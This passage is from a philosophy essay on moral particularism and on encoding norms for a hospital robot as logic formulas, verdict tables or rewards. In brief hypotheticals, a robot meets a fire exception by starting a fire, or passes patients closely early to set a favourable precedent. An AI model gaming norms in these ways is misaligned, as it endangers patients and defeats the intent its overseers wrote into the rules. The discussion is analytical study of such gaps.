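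McKeever and Ridge also argue that there must be a complete list. A wise person reliably reaches the right verdict in new circumstances, and they think this is possible only if finitely many considerations can be reasons and finitely many conditions can affect them. Critics reply that even the wisest people might fail in a situation unlike any they had known. If so, their success elsewhere doesn't require a complete set of principles.

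Their other objection is that if any feature can be a reason in a suitable context, then pain and the colour of a shoelace seem to be on a par. Some particularists answer that pain is a reason by default and shoelace colour is not. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most ways of drawing this distinction are implausible or don't help. A robot that learns from examples needs something like it, because 30 yes-or-no features that might all matter in combination produce about a billion cases to judge.

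### What finite learners must have picked up

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against the claim that morality is "shapeless". *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defines this as the claim that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. People learn "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply the words to new acts and largely agree. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, the examples could not have taught anyone how to classify new acts. They conclude that there must be a pattern, which someone could in principle state.

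McDowell says that learning becomes harder to explain if the pupil must extract a formula that no teacher can state. He prefers the explanation that people share a human nature and a way of life, and that teaching refines their existing sense of which situations are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the argument from patterns seems in the end to rely on defining moral words in descriptive terms, which no particularist would accept.

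The two explanations are compatible up to a point. A human brain is finite, so whatever sorts the cases is finite too. But the pattern might be enormously long, or might look like a pattern only to creatures with human reactions, as the pattern in what people find funny probably does. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that when moral words seem to escape descriptive definition, general factors that also apply to non-evaluative words explain why. If McDowell is right about learning, a program could be given the same examples as a trainee nurse and still classify new cases differently, because it started with a different standard of similarity.

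### Where legal reasoning departs from classical logic

In classical logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but a new fact can reverse a moral or legal verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give an example in which we learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life and judge it right. Finally, we learn that many more people died as a result and judge it wrong again.

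Jespersen, Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, repeat a legal example of a different kind. Two crimes each carry two years in prison, and a defendant has certainly committed one of them, but nobody can prove which. Classical logic implies that he must serve two years. A court has to acquit him of both charges. A reward of 1 for every deserved sentence would agree with the logic, because he deserves two years either way. To match the court, the designer has to make proof of a particular crime the condition for punishment:

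$$(\mathit{provedA} \vee \mathit{provedB}) \rightarrow \mathit{prison}$$

Evidence that a defendant committed one of two offenses, A or B, does not establish either "he committed A" or "he committed B". Constructive logic comes closer to how courts treat evidence, because it accepts "A or B" only from someone who can show which of the two holds.

"Unless" is also hard to encode. Logic textbooks treat "A unless B" as "A or B", so the two parts can be swapped without changing the meaning. Jespersen and colleagues note that in ordinary use they often can't be. The compliance specification for the isolation norm and its fire exception uses the textbook reading, so a robot whose goal is to go in could satisfy it by starting a fire.

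Their main subject is a European regulation on rest for lorry and bus drivers, which computers enforce. A driver who takes a shortened weekly rest must make up the time before the end of the third week after it. The text sets no earliest date, so extra rest taken three years earlier would count. A faithful formula would copy this loophole, and a programmer who closed it would be deciding what the law is. They want legislators to write such laws with mathematical precision, but only where the terms are clear and largely quantitative, and they doubt that intention is such a term.

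These examples show that a translator has to be careful, but in each of them a better formula exists.

### A table of verdicts

Suppose the hospital's building has finitely many states and actions, every shift lasts a fixed number of steps, and each possible run has a fixed verdict. A table can then list every run with its verdict, and a finite automaton can accept only the label sequences that comply. An LTLf formula can describe each compliant run and join the descriptions with "or". If the state records the run so far, a reward function can give −1 at the last step of a forbidden run and 0 otherwise. For norms that judge policies, such as equal service to two wards, the table would have to list policies instead of runs, but it would still encode the norm, even where no expected reward could reproduce the verdicts.

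So under these conditions, every norm has an encoding. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes particularists as claiming that nobody can state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason. In a finite model with fixed verdicts, that claim is false. Particularists can reply that their claim was about the world and that the modeller has already decided which facts a state records. If a verdict depends on a patient's blindness and the state omits it, one row of the table covers two cases with different verdicts. For McDowell, seeing which fact matters is a large part of what a virtuous person can do, and the table presupposes that someone has already done this.

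Philosophers disagree about whether such a table contains rules. *Virtues and rules* argues that even particularists must accept rules in this sense, because two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way, so particularists and their opponents disagree only about how fine-grained the rules are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most participants in the debate deny that a complete list of verdicts amounts to principles, since it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. For a designer, the worse problem is that somebody must supply the verdicts, and with 400 positions, five reliable moves and 5,000 steps, there are more than $10^{3497}$ of them. Governatori made a similar complaint about specifications that people can write only after working out which runs break the law.

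A norm might still resist encoding in four weaker ways.

### No short encoding

Twenty yes-or-no facts give 1,048,576 possible situations, and a complete table of verdicts takes one bit for each. Most tables have no description much shorter than the table itself. Fewer than $2^k$ descriptions are shorter than $k$ bits, so fewer than one table in 500 has a description that saves even 10 bits. This holds for any fixed language, so for an arbitrary norm, choosing between a formula and a reward function makes little difference to the length of the description.

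If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that people learn norms from examples, then human norms follow a pattern, though it may be too long for anyone to write out. In that case, a learned reward has a clear advantage over a formula or a hand-written reward, because training can set millions of parameters that nobody has to choose. The advantage depends on the pattern, because if the verdicts were random, training on half the table would not help the learner predict the other half.

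### No encoding before the cases arise

McDowell's fourth premise seems most plausible as a claim about timing. People can extend a code to cover an unforeseen case after it occurs, but the next one may be different. Open texture presents the same difficulty, which affects formulas and hand-written rewards equally. A learned reward gives an answer in every new case, but like the pupil who reached 1,000, it may have matched every example so far and still go on in a way nobody intended.

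The three differ more in how easily the hospital can correct them. As with the Privacy Act, adding one default may make the same correction as several changes to an LTL specification, and a hand-written reward may need as many changes as the LTL specification. Retraining a learned reward requires only new examples, but it can change verdicts on cases that nobody was reviewing.

Some norms change because people apply them, as when a court's decision becomes a precedent. Suppose the hospital has ruled that passing a patient at 0.5 metres is careless and at 1.5 metres is fine, and it settles each new case by the nearest earlier ruling. If a pass at 0.9 metres comes up first, it is closer to 0.5, so it counts as careless. A later pass at 1.1 metres is then closest to 0.9 and counts as careless too. If the pass at 1.1 metres comes first, it is closer to 1.5, so it counts as fine, and the later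 pass at 0.9 metres also counts as fine because it is closest to 1.1.

A fixed table from distances to verdicts cannot represent this norm, but a table that also lists the earlier rulings can, and so can a formula or a reward if the state records those rulings. However, a robot that maximises such a reward and wants to use narrow gaps later has a reason to pass at 1.1 metres early on to set a favourable precedent. If a committee uses its own judgement instead of following the nearest ruling, nobody can write down in advance what the norm will require, and the robot can only predict the committee's decision or ask for it.

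### No encoding that survives a move

A table of runs is useless in a building with a different floor plan. A formula over labels works there if the labels still mark what matters. So does a hand-written reward, unless its penalties depend on the map, as the merchant's did.

Holism makes it especially risky to use a learned reward in a new setting. If the training hospital had no blind patients, "silence is good" and "silence is good unless the patient is blind" both fit every example, so a robot that moves to an eye hospital may approach its new patients silently. A hand-written rule could have the same gap, but staff at the eye hospital could find it by reading the rule, as with the definition that left out toddlers.

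### No verdict to encode

Two nurses may agree on every fact about a pass and still disagree about whether it was careless, with no argument that settles the matter. McDowell thinks one of them may still see the case correctly, and that "don't you see?" can be an honest appeal to reason even when it convinces nobody. He rejects the common conclusion that either one nurse has failed to put her reasons into words or the question has no right answer.

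If a case has no right answer, an encoding should leave it open. Logic can do this with one formula for clear compliance and another for clear violation, so that some runs satisfy neither. A single reward, hand-written or learned, has to rank the doubtful pass against all the others, as it did with incommensurable options. If McDowell is right and there is an answer, the hospital still has no agreed way to tell which nurse's verdicts to encode, whether in logic, a hand-written reward or a learned one.

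### Acting for the right reason

McDowell says that an act does not show kindness if the agent needed some outside incentive, such as a good reputation. Suppose the hospital wants its staff to sit with lonely patients out of kindness. One nurse does so because the patients are lonely, and another because the supervisor is watching. If the supervisor always watches, the two may behave identically in every situation that can arise. A table of runs or of policies then assigns them the same verdict. As with intention, the encoding has to include something inside the agent to distinguish them.

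McDowell says that when courage requires someone to stay, the danger is "silenced" for a courageous person, meaning that it no longer counts as a reason to leave, not even an outweighed one. A weighted sum always leaves the danger in the calculation, whereas Horty's defaults can represent silencing by setting a reason aside. However, a program that sets the danger aside may choose the same act every time as one in which other reasons outweigh it.

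A finite program has finitely many internal states, so a table could in principle list those as well, but someone would first have to say which of them amount to acting out of kindness. Rewarding the agent for being in such a state is also a problem if the agent chooses its acts by calculating future reward. It would then be sitting with the patient for the reward, which is the kind of outside incentive McDowell excludes. A trained agent need not have this problem, because training can shape what an agent responds to without the agent representing the reward.
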